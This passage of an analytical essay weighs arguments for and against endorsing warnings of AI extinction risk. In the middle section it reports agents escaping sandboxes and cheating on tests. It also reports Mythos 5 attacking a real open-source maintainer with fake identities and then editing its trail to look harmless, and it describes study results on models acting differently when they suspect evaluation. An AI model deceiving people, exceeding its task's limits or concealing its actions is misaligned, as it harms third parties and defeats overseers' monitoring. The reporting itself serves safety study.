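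Price replies that the objection is reasonable in general but irrelevant here, because researchers' estimates of the danger from AI are "very far from tiny". The philosopher Richard Chappell goes further. In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025), he argues that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high, whatever the other 99% of our credible models imply. A critical reply, *Epistemics (Part 10)*, calls this "the nontrivial probability gambit", and the criticism identifies a real weakness. People can easily pick 1% because it sounds modest, but it is a huge overestimate if the true chance is one in a billion. Chappell accepts that a mugger's astronomical claims deserve proportionately tiny probabilities, but he finds existential risk more credible than that.

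The better reply is that the case for concern does not need astronomical numbers. Jones's central case counts only people alive today, and the thresholds in the table start at 0.1%. The objection defeats arguments that multiply a one-in-a-billion chance by trillions of possible future people, but it does not apply to a 5% chance of losing the eight billion people alive now.

### Whether anyone can estimate the probability

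A more serious objection is that the 5% estimate has no sound basis. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) examine how a forecaster might persuade a sceptic. Insurers can count past car accidents, but nothing like extinction by AI has ever happened. Deaths caused by AI so far are no guide because they come from current systems and the fear is about future ones, as titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. Scientists can estimate the risk of a giant asteroid impact by extrapolating from thousands of small ones, but no theory allows a similar extrapolation for technology and politics.

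Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record doesn't show that a forecaster's estimates of tiny risks can be trusted. They imagine two forecasters, one who always gives an event's true probability and one who does the same but never goes below 1%. Telling them apart reliably would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. Someone who wildly exaggerates every tiny risk could therefore have an excellent record for life.

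That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and skilled forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. At the end, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 still ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The skilled forecasters' median was 0.38%. If extinction would be a thousand times as bad as the downside of endorsing the warnings, an expert at 0.25% should endorse them only if doing so has more than a 40% chance of working, while an expert at 12% should do so if it has more than about a 0.8% chance. If the chance of working is between those two figures, the decision depends on whose estimate of the risk you accept.

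Price replies that the Challenger engineers had no large trials either, and that people who have to choose must work with rough estimates, since doing nothing is also a choice. This is correct but incomplete, because the engineers did know a good deal about rubber seals. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay, adds that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but it is hard to see how they can know that if nobody can estimate the risk.

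Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, wants policymakers to ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against catastrophe, because a single probability doesn't show how much is unknown. If you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank, you have firm evidence for a star on one side in six, but up to four sides might have one, and a natural guess at the probability of rolling a star is one in three. Similarly, an expert who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe may have solid evidence on both sides, with three times as much against it as for it, or almost no evidence either way, in the same proportion. Lohn suggests that admitting so much ignorance might justify stronger action. It might, but ignorance also makes it plausible that a ban would be a disaster.

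Price and his opponents disagree less than they seem to, because they are assigning the burden of proof for different acts. Price puts it on people who want to ignore a danger. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on governments that want to restrict what people may build, because they think a state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. One can consistently hold that nobody has justified dismissing the risk and that an estimate like 5% cannot justify a ban. Narayanan and Kapoor still favour policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and Englander reasonably asks that such policies also help if it is high.

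### What insiders owe the public

Price's argument applies to anyone with influence. Employees of AI companies may have a further duty, because they know things that the people at risk do not. Thirteen current and former employees made this case in a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that companies hold private information about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, with only weak obligations to share it with governments and none to share it with the public. They argued that employees were therefore among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking. Whistleblower laws did not help much, they added, since those laws focus on illegal acts and many of the dangers involved nothing illegal.

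The signatories asked for limited freedoms. They accepted that companies may protect trade secrets and that employees should first raise concerns through a proper anonymous channel if one exists. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

Professional ethics supports endorsing the warnings. The code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) obliges computing professionals to report "any signs of system risks that might result in harm", and to consider blowing the whistle if their leaders do not act. An older version applied only where the damage might be serious. Both versions caution that misguided reporting can do harm.

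Oddly, investors have a clearer right to be told about existential risks from AI than the people who might die. American companies must describe their risks in a prospectus before selling shares to the public, and Fortune (2026) noted that for Anthropic and OpenAI these might include existential ones.

It is less clear that this duty covers a warning like Coxon's. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, quotes the journalist Ian Krietzberg, who objected that Coxon was not blowing the whistle, since he revealed no private information about either company's practices. A duty to disclose facts is easier to defend than a duty to share one's fears, which outsiders cannot check. Still, the public would want to know that people who have seen the unreleased models are frightened, just as passengers would want to know that the mechanics refuse to fly. Forlini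 suggests that Coxon's vagueness may make it easier for others to speak, because they will feel less pressure to prove everything.

The argument for a duty to warn is strong, but it supports a duty to be candid, whatever one's view. Hubinger, who puts the risk above 10%, should say so, and a colleague who has seen the same evidence and thinks the fear is overblown should say that too. The duty is weaker for university researchers, who know no company's secrets, but they should still give an honest opinion when asked.

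### Waiting for proof

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that by the time concrete evidence of an existential risk exists, it may be too late to act. Institutions take years to build. The United States dropped the first atomic bombs in 1945, but the International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957, and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons took effect only in 1970. Researchers who stay silent until they can prove that AI is dangerous may leave no time to build similar safeguards.

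In terms of the earlier sum, waiting gives people a better estimate of *p* but lowers *e*, because the better evidence may come too late to use. Suppose a warning has a 2% chance of averting catastrophe today and a 0.2% chance once the proof arrives. With the same ratio of loss to cost, researchers should speak today if they think the risk is above 5%, but after waiting they should speak only if they think it is above 50%.

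The main objection is that there will be time to react. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the "Checkpoints for Intervention" argument, which holds that AI will pass through stages at which people can notice trouble and step in. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* took a similar position in July 2025. It argued that there was "still plenty of time" to solve the problem, mainly because AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research, even at the level of an ordinary technician.

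About a year after the forecast of plenty of time, the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" thought automated AI research might be close. In September 2026 Pachocki called the race towards self-improving models risky and said he favoured binding rules to slow it down.

This does not refute the idea of checkpoints. The escape of OpenAI's models into Hugging Face's systems looks like a checkpoint, but the employees' letter that followed asked for slowdown tools that did not yet exist. People can notice a danger in time and still be unable to do anything about it. The argument from lead time is therefore strongest for preparations that are slow to build and easy to abandon, such as methods for checking what a rival is training. It is weaker for early restrictions, which sacrifice a great deal if the danger never comes.

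### Silence as reassurance

Coxon's complaint that senior people moderate their language suggests another reason to speak. If the public expects experts to raise the alarm when they are worried, it will take their silence to mean that all is well.

Silence from experts is most misleading when listeners overestimate how freely experts can talk, which is one reason the confidentiality agreements mattered. Suppose listeners think it equally likely that the experts are worried or calm, and expect worried experts to speak up 80% of the time. If they hear nothing, they should lower their estimate of the chance that the experts are worried from 50% to about 17%. But if they know that contracts and embarrassment keep nine in ten worried experts quiet, they should lower it only to about 47%.

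The argument that experts' silence reassures the public was stronger before 2023. Now that Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of others have spoken publicly about the risk, one more professor's silence reassures nobody. Silence from a professional society or a company's leadership probably still reassures people. As with the duty to warn, the remedy is for people to say what they think. A researcher can do that without raising an alarm, for example by putting the risk at 1% and explaining why.

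### Endorsing the risk without the remedy

Even a researcher who accepts all this may not want a pause or a ban. Kapoor and Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, agree that people may misuse AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, but they oppose controlling who can have powerful models. Controls on nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and were enforceable only because enriched uranium is hard to get. The methods for building AI are widely known, and freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that governments would need ever more power over research and publishing to delay access by a few months. They prefer resilience, which means defences that work wherever an attack comes from, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and securing hospitals' computers.

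Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a risk does not justify every remedy, and people who endorse the warnings can agree, as the Center for AI Safety's statement allows. Narayanan and Kapoor strongly disagree with the substance of that statement, but called it "admirably blunt" because it contained no made-up numbers. Their preferred defences are less convincing against the danger that Coxon and Hubinger describe. Screening DNA orders would close off one route to a catastrophe, but a system more capable than its supervisors could look for others.

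Separating the risk from the remedy also has a drawback. Forlini complained that Coxon's warning asked for nothing in particular, and such a warning probably has a lower *e*. Naming a remedy gives legislators something to vote for, but researchers then need evidence that the remedy would work, in addition to evidence that the danger is real. Their knowledge of AI qualifies them to speak about the danger, but it helps them much less in predicting how China would respond to a treaty.

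## What is the case for dismissing the warnings as hype?

Some critics argue that AI is very unlikely to wipe out humanity, and others argue that talk of extinction does harm whatever the odds. Many make both arguments, but only the first could justify telling the public that the risk is negligible. A researcher who privately puts the risk at 10% and thinks that discussing it helps the wrong people has a reason to keep quiet or choose different words, but would be dishonest in telling the public not to worry.

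Not every critic of the warnings thinks they are a sales pitch, although the word "hype" suggests one. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the science writer Philip Ball both attacked the warnings of September 2026 but think Coxon was sincere. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, defended Coxon against false stories about his career and treated him as a good source on what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, accepted that Hubinger had also acted in good faith.

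Both critics think AI can do harm. Ball wants urgent laws against fraud and deepfakes. *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that Marcus expects AI to cost lives and considers the industry's self-regulation inadequate. He introduced *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book on extinction, with the advice "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." LeCun comes much closer to dismissing the warnings outright.

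### The missing path to extinction

Marcus's main objection is that nobody has shown how superintelligent machines would kill every human being, even if they wanted to take over and people could not unplug them. He writes that he has never seen anyone in the movement handle that question with any sophistication, and he thinks the part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book that attempts it is weak. Ball complains that Coxon, when CNN asked him for a scenario, pointed to the break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models were trying to cheat on a test.

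A review of the same book in Lawfare also found its thesis unproven. The reviewer thought extinction depends on how hard it is to align AI, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman system. The book does not settle any of these questions.

Sceptics sometimes turn this into an argument about probability. They say that extinction requires a long series of conditions to hold, and that the failure of any one would prevent it. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) include this argument in *AI Risk Skepticism*, which catalogues sceptics' arguments in order to rebut them. The two reply that AI already does harm and becomes more dangerous as it improves, which doesn't address the argument.

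If catastrophe requires six steps, and each has a 60% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the overall chance is just under 5%, about the median in the AI Impacts survey. If each step's chance were about 22%, the overall chance would be about 0.01%, LeCun's upper limit. A long series of required steps is therefore a good reason to distrust Yudkowsky's 95%, but it makes the risk negligible only if the individual steps are unlikely. There may also be several routes to catastrophe, and each additional route raises the total.

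Some people have tried to describe the routes. The mathematician Timothy Gowers cites a paper by Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman that classifies the ways AI might kill everyone and gives example scenarios for each. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, admits that until recently he had objections that make people who know the subject roll their eyes, such as that AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. He is still very unsure how large the risk is, but asks people who dismiss it to learn and answer the standard replies. A list of scenarios shows that people have thought about the missing step, but not that any of the scenarios is likely.

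Many people who fear AI reply that they don't need to know how it would cause a catastrophe, just as a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion without being able to predict the moves. The analogy is fair up to a point, but chess players start with equal pieces, whereas humans would start with the armies, factories and power stations. A beginner with enough extra pieces can beat a champion. Nobody knows how large humanity's advantage is, or how much of it people will have handed to AI systems by the time of a conflict.

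Marcus also asks for a path to "complete annihilation", which is more than an existential risk requires. Humanity could permanently lose control of its future while billions of people stayed alive, and that outcome takes fewer steps. His objection is therefore stronger against confident predictions of extinction by 2030 than against the claim that people might lose control for good, though nobody has described a convincing path to that either.

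### What technical experts know

Sanders told the BBC's Newsnight that you would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts themselves give these warnings. Marcus thinks these experts know how to build AI but have no special knowledge of how the world works. He says they imagine a war between humans and machines but know nothing about war. Ball makes a similar complaint about Hinton, whose claims about AI and consciousness exasperate cognitive scientists.

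This is a good objection to part of what Hubinger said. Making a superintelligent system do what its developers intend is a problem in his own field, so his admission that Anthropic has no plan for doing so deserves a lot of weight. But his estimate of more than 10% also depends on how governments, armies and ordinary people would respond, and he knows no more about that than many outsiders.

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament slightly supports Marcus. Its skilled forecasters, who were generalists, gave a median near the low end of the AI experts' estimates, but no one can yet tell which group was right.

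The objection also applies to sceptics. LeCun's expertise is in neural networks and Marcus's is in cognitive science, so neither has special authority to say that humanity would win. If nobody in the debate understands how such a conflict would go, people should be less sure of the outcome rather than assume it would be good. A former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, who does have expertise in war, signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, though we can't infer from his signature what scenario he had in mind.

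### Forecasts that failed

Ball argues that people who work in AI have mostly been wrong in their predictions. Predictions of doom have a poor record too. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, mentions Malthus's population catastrophe, the Y2K computer bug and Yudkowsky's past prediction that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010".

A newer example is *AI 2027*, an influential scenario from 2025 in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. It forecasts the length of the tasks AI will be able to complete by itself, measured by the time a person would need. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI. For tasks that the AI completes 80% of the time, the scenario's forecast was 111 times what OpenAI found and 114 times what Google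 found. Estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores were too high by factors of 33 and 41. The gap at OpenAI widened between June and October.

Naam's figures are a good reason to doubt anyone who predicts the year of a catastrophe. They are much weaker evidence about whether the danger is real, because a catastrophe could still happen ten years later than predicted.

Sceptics have also forecast badly. In 2015 Ng thought evil AI might be centuries away, and between 2022 and 2023 the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts moved their forecasts much earlier. Bad forecasting on both sides seems a poor reason to trust the more comforting forecasts.

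Any record of past extinction forecasts can contain only failures, since nobody would be left to record a success. This limits what people can learn from having survived so far, though it doesn't excuse Yudkowsky's date. As Shariatmadari puts it, someone can be a "serial doom-monger" and "still be right".

### Whether AI will remain a controllable tool

LeCun thinks developers can control AI and blames recent accidents on poor engineering. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that OpenAI's agents got out because their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and called such incidents "totally preventable". Ball quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell making much the same point. She says OpenAI had turned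 off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet, and that its staff could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention.

LeCun made the argument more fully in Seoul on 12 October 2026, as 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He called an AI takeover science fiction and said that outside mathematics and software, today's systems mostly reproduce what people already know. He said developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, and that with proper safety standards, building AI is safer than building jets. He also said that no superhuman system can suddenly appear and dominate humanity, because AI advances gradually in one area after another.

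The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has since published detailed evidence on some of these claims. In July 2026 it tested seven models on a cybersecurity challenge, in 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no real-world harm.

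Much of this fits LeCun's diagnosis. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, turned off the filters that block cyberattacks, and was not monitoring the runs live. It had also set up some runs wrongly, so the agent believed there was no legitimate solution. But AISI points out that agents behaved this way even in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. Mitchell's condition that staff be paying attention also matters a good deal. AISI ended every run within an hour of its alarm on 28 July, but the behaviour had started on 25 July.

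AISI's researchers then investigated why Mythos 5 had attacked real people. During a long task, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access or asked it directly about the situation.

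With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. For some models, this result depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

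These results weaken LeCun's argument about fine-tuning, because Mythos 5 gave the safe answer and attacked anyway. They also make it hard to say that such agents only do what people ask. AISI had asked for a solution to a puzzle, and an explicit instruction stopped most of the simulated attacks but not all of them. (The researchers note that people would normally give such an instruction in the prompt and not in a summary, so it might work better in practice.)

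LeCun could reply that developers will fix the problem. Anthropic, which has an interest in agreeing, describes Mythos 5 as an outlier in its own assessment and reports that biased reasoning has decreased across its models over time. Of the seven models, only Opus 5.5, a newer one, did not share the problem. However, Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected an alignment test, in which case it might behave worse when it suspects nothing. Newer models are also not always better. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that this OpenAI model attacked more often than two of its predecessors.

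LeCun's comparison with jets depends on having the right safety standards, and the July incident shows how easily standards fall behind. AISI, which exists to test dangerous systems, admits it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable. Even if each incident is preventable, as LeCun says, someone still has to prevent all the serious ones.

None of this shows that AI is about to take over. The agents were trying to finish a task, nothing in AISI's account suggests they sought power for its own sake, and a single careful maintainer defeated the worst attack. But the worry is no longer entirely speculative. AISI writes that this sort of goal-directed deception had until recently been "largely theoretical", and people have now watched an agent deceive strangers to achieve its goal. The step from such deception to extinction is as speculative as before.

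### How gradual progress is

LeCun's claim that no AI will suddenly outstrip humanity depends on progress staying gradual. OpenAI published data that bear on this in November 2026. They concern pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. Its error on text it hasn't seen is called the loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, covers 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5 and tested on a fixed sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

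The change may have a mundane explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then got two years of delayed improvements at once. If that is right, the pace should slow once the backlog is used up. This is an outsider's guess, but it fits how abrupt the change was.

Loss is also an incomplete measure of what a finished system can do, because it does not depend on the second stage of training, which teaches a model to do things like write code and solve science problems (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Two broader measures of capability show no sudden change, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively suggests that loss and these measures don't match because models differ in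 how well they use the extra text they can write while working on a problem.

The new data weaken the assumption that progress comes at a steady rate, but they are far from showing a sudden jump to superintelligence. Even if LeCun is right that progress is gradual, he could be wrong to find that reassuring. AISI's decision about internet access, for example, was reasonable for earlier models and became dangerous as models gradually improved.

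### The harm that doomsday talk might do

The best-known argument about the warnings' effects comes from a 2023 editorial in Nature. The editors wrote that the idea of an all-powerful machine encourages nations to compete to develop and control it. They argued that this helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. They also objected that doomsday talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, told Nature that the industry leaders' letters were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

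Whether warnings encourage a race depends on which part of them governments hear. A government that expects to control a superintelligence has a strong reason to build one first, but if it believes nobody can control one, winning the race would be no better than losing. Most warnings combine two claims, that AI will be enormously powerful and that people may lose control of it, and an ambitious politician may listen only to the first. The editors added that a race to build military AI was already under way, which suggests that governments do not need to hear about extinction to start competing.

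Critics disagree about how the warnings affect AI companies. Marcus says that whenever people scream that AI will kill everyone, venture capitalists "toss in billions more". LeCun told Forlini that the warnings are "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". They could both be partly right if the warnings impress investors and frighten customers. But a critic who says that companies spread these fears for profit has to explain why LeCun, who has spent years in the industry, thinks they are bad for business.

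The complaint about a narrow group was stronger in 2023. Since then, people as different as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry have signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, but Ball thinks the underlying problem remains. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he notes that people asked little about the basis for Coxon's and Hubinger's claims because they assumed that whoever makes the technology must know best. When Hinton told Newsnight that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter's only response was a stunned "Wow". This is a fair criticism of the coverage, and the remedy is to question such claims harder and to invite people who know about war and politics. These experts might conclude that the risk is smaller or larger than Hubinger thinks.

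Ball also worries that stories about AI "going rogue" excuse the companies. He points out that a report OpenAI commissioned on the Hugging Face incident described the agents as "coordinators" and "recruiters", as if they were staff. But OpenAI can be fully responsible for the incident even if its models were hard to control, so holding the company responsible doesn't show that the models are harmless.

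In the Prospect essay, Ball says the real counter-argument to the warnings is about "the framing", not the numbers or probabilities. This may be the right way to criticise a news cycle, but it has no bearing on how large the risk is. The same is true of everything in Nature's editorial. If the editorial is right about all the side effects, researchers should be more careful about how they warn people, and in some cases might do better to say nothing, but they would still have no reason to tell anyone that the danger is negligible.

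### What a speaker's motive can show

Each side accuses the other of having an agenda. LeCun says people in AI safety usually have one, by which he means effective altruism, and he calls Amodei "deluded". But he founded AMI Labs and argues that AI needs an entirely new kind of system, so he may gain if people think today's language models are limited and if governments don't slow development.

A motive to give a warning can make that warning weaker evidence. Suppose you think there is a 5% chance that some danger is real, and an expert warns you about it. If the expert would give the warning 80% of the time when the danger is real and only 10% of the time when it isn't, your estimate should rise to about 30%. If the expert owns shares in a company that gains from the warning, and would give it 80% of the time either way, your estimate should stay at 5%. It should not fall below 5%, because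 a warning the expert would have given anyway is not evidence that the danger is absent.

Sincerity matters for the same reason, but sincere people can be wrong. Marcus had signed the letter calling for a pause but not the one-sentence statement on extinction. In CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023), he asked why people who really thought AI posed an existential risk were "working on this at all". The obvious answer is that they expect less careful rivals to build it if they stop. By 2026 Marcus accepted that at least some companies really do believe in the risk, and found it terrifying that they had talked themselves into continuing. He still thinks they are wrong about extinction, and Ball suspects that the industry has come to believe its own myths.

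A speaker's motives matter most when listeners have no other way to judge a claim. Ball complains that no one seems curious how Hubinger arrived at 10%. Without that reasoning, readers can trust the number only as far as they trust Hubinger's judgment and independence, so it is reasonable to ask what he stands to gain from stating it. LeCun's claim that poor safeguards caused the accidents requires much less trust, because AISI has published enough about its own incident for readers to see where he is right and where he is wrong.

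## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

Critics often complain that the warnings distract people from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions, deepfakes and lost jobs. Ball calls them a distraction in his headline, and Marcus thinks a constant focus on "end-of-the-world fantasies" has made things worse. One expert in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* suggested that this might happen because books about superintelligence contain wonderful stories, which make the subject easy to talk about. The expert added that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there.

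The distraction claim is true only if warnings about extinction draw attention or resources away from present harms, and present harms deserve them more. Surveys and counts can test the first condition but not the second. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% might agree that attention has shifted and think the shift was justified.

Talk of extinction might make readers worry less about bias, lead journalists and legislators to neglect it, or draw donors' money and researchers' careers to other work. Any one of these could happen without the others. For example, readers could worry about both problems while donors, who can spend each dollar only once, gave less to work on bias.

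### What readers worry about

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of extinction draws readers' attention away from present harms. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people, each of whom took part in only one. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

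Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second read about AI's present dangers, a third about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines came from real stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ between groups in content but not in tone.

Participants in the first experiment then rated AI's capability to cause various harms. The researchers later realised that this question might mix up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each harm was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In the third they asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

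The table compares people who read about existential risk with people who read nothing. Testing many hypotheses at once makes some chance results almost inevitable, so the last column shows whether the difference remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for this.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
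| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

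Reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing it. It did not reliably make them take present harms less seriously, and in the first experiment they thought AI slightly more capable of causing those too. Only the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment fits the distraction claim, and it just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third experiment found a small rise instead. A simple average of the second and third results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which would hardly matter even if it were real.

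Participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, even after reading about extinction. Oddly, they rated the two as roughly equal in impact. A ten-point scale may be too narrow to separate job losses from the end of humanity, or people may not have taken the worst scenarios literally.

The paper's title makes a stronger claim than Hoes did in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said only that talking about long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones. Her caution is right, because reading five headlines once is very different from reading such headlines for years. By 2024 the control group had probably seen plenty of them anyway. The survey also reminded everyone of present harms by asking about them. The critics are concerned about people who might go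 a year without thinking about biased algorithms, yet still call them serious when a researcher brings them up.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites the experiments and concludes that people should generally assume such distraction claims are false. That conclusion goes too far, because the experiments are good evidence about readers but did not test editors, legislators or donors.

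### What journalists cover

Extinction does not seem to have crowded other dangers out of the news, since few articles about AI's harms cover it. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify 16,312 English-language articles about AI's negative effects, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. About 51% covered societal risks such as job losses and political manipulation, 33% covered legal and rights issues such as privacy and discrimination, and only 7% covered existential risks.

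Right-leaning outlets covered existential risks in 9.1% of articles, compared with 6.8% for left-leaning outlets. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a closer look at American news by the same team, found that when right-leaning outlets wrote about unsafe AI, they concentrated on mass harm and extinction, while left-leaning outlets wrote about failings such as ChatGPT's weak guardrails.

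These figures are rough. Paywalls and dead links blocked access to about three quarters of the articles the team had selected, and GPT-4o plainly misclassified about 15% of a test sample. The count also gives a front-page interview the same weight as a short item on an inside page. More importantly, the figures combine nearly three years of news, so we cannot tell from them whether coverage of bias fell after the warnings of spring 2023. Campaigners may fairly complain that environmental harm got less than 2% of the coverage, but extinction got too little coverage to be a likely cause.

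### What legislators worked on

Swoboda and colleagues cite an early check by Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance, of what happened after the 2023 letters. Grunewald is closer to the people who worry about existential risk than to their critics, but looked for evidence on both sides.

In late 2023, legislators and officials were still working on present harms. President Biden's executive order that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress had introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and interference in elections. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, however, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. Grunewald counted this as some evidence that existential risk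 was drawing attention away from present harms, but thought it weak because an international summit is a natural place to discuss global dangers.

Grunewald also looked at Google searches. Interest in most of the best-known critics and their organisations held steady or grew. Using a statistical model, Grunewald mostly found no clear effect of interest in existential risk on other searches, though it seemed to reduce searches about copyright and increase searches for Bender. The model assumes that general interest in AI was the only thing driving both kinds of search, which Grunewald admits is unrealistic.

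Grunewald could cover only the first few months. American states have since passed many more laws on other AI issues than on catastrophe. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* reports that they enacted 144 AI laws in 2025, two of them on the safety of frontier models. The Free State Foundation (2026) counted 188 bills on deepfakes in 38 states in the 2026 session. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* lists six states where legislators had introduced bills on catastrophic risks that year. Illinois passed one of them, becoming the third state with such a law, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*.

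Counting laws can mislead, because one law on frontier models may matter more than twenty on deepfakes. Only 28 of the 144 laws put specific duties on private companies, and the two safety laws make up a bigger share of those 28 than of the full 144. MultiState also calls these two the year's "headline-grabbing" laws, which suggests that they got attention far out of proportion to their number.

Better evidence comes from reports in which state committees set out their concerns about AI. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) read all 18 they could find, nearly all from 2023 to 2025. Eleven mentioned discrimination or toxic content, but only three mentioned environmental harm and only three the concentration of power. None mentioned AI pursuing its own goals against human interests, although 48% of the research papers and reports used for comparison did. So something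 other than discussion of runaway AI must have led the committees to neglect environmental harm and the concentration of power.

### Whether warnings cause the neglect

The fact that legislators still work on present harms does not show that they do as much as they would have done without the warnings. To argue that they do less, critics need an account of how the warnings get in the way. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct one in order to test it. (One of the team, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised several of the warnings.)

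As they reconstruct the argument, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, helps executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to concentrate on future systems. These effects distract everyone from present harms. They ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

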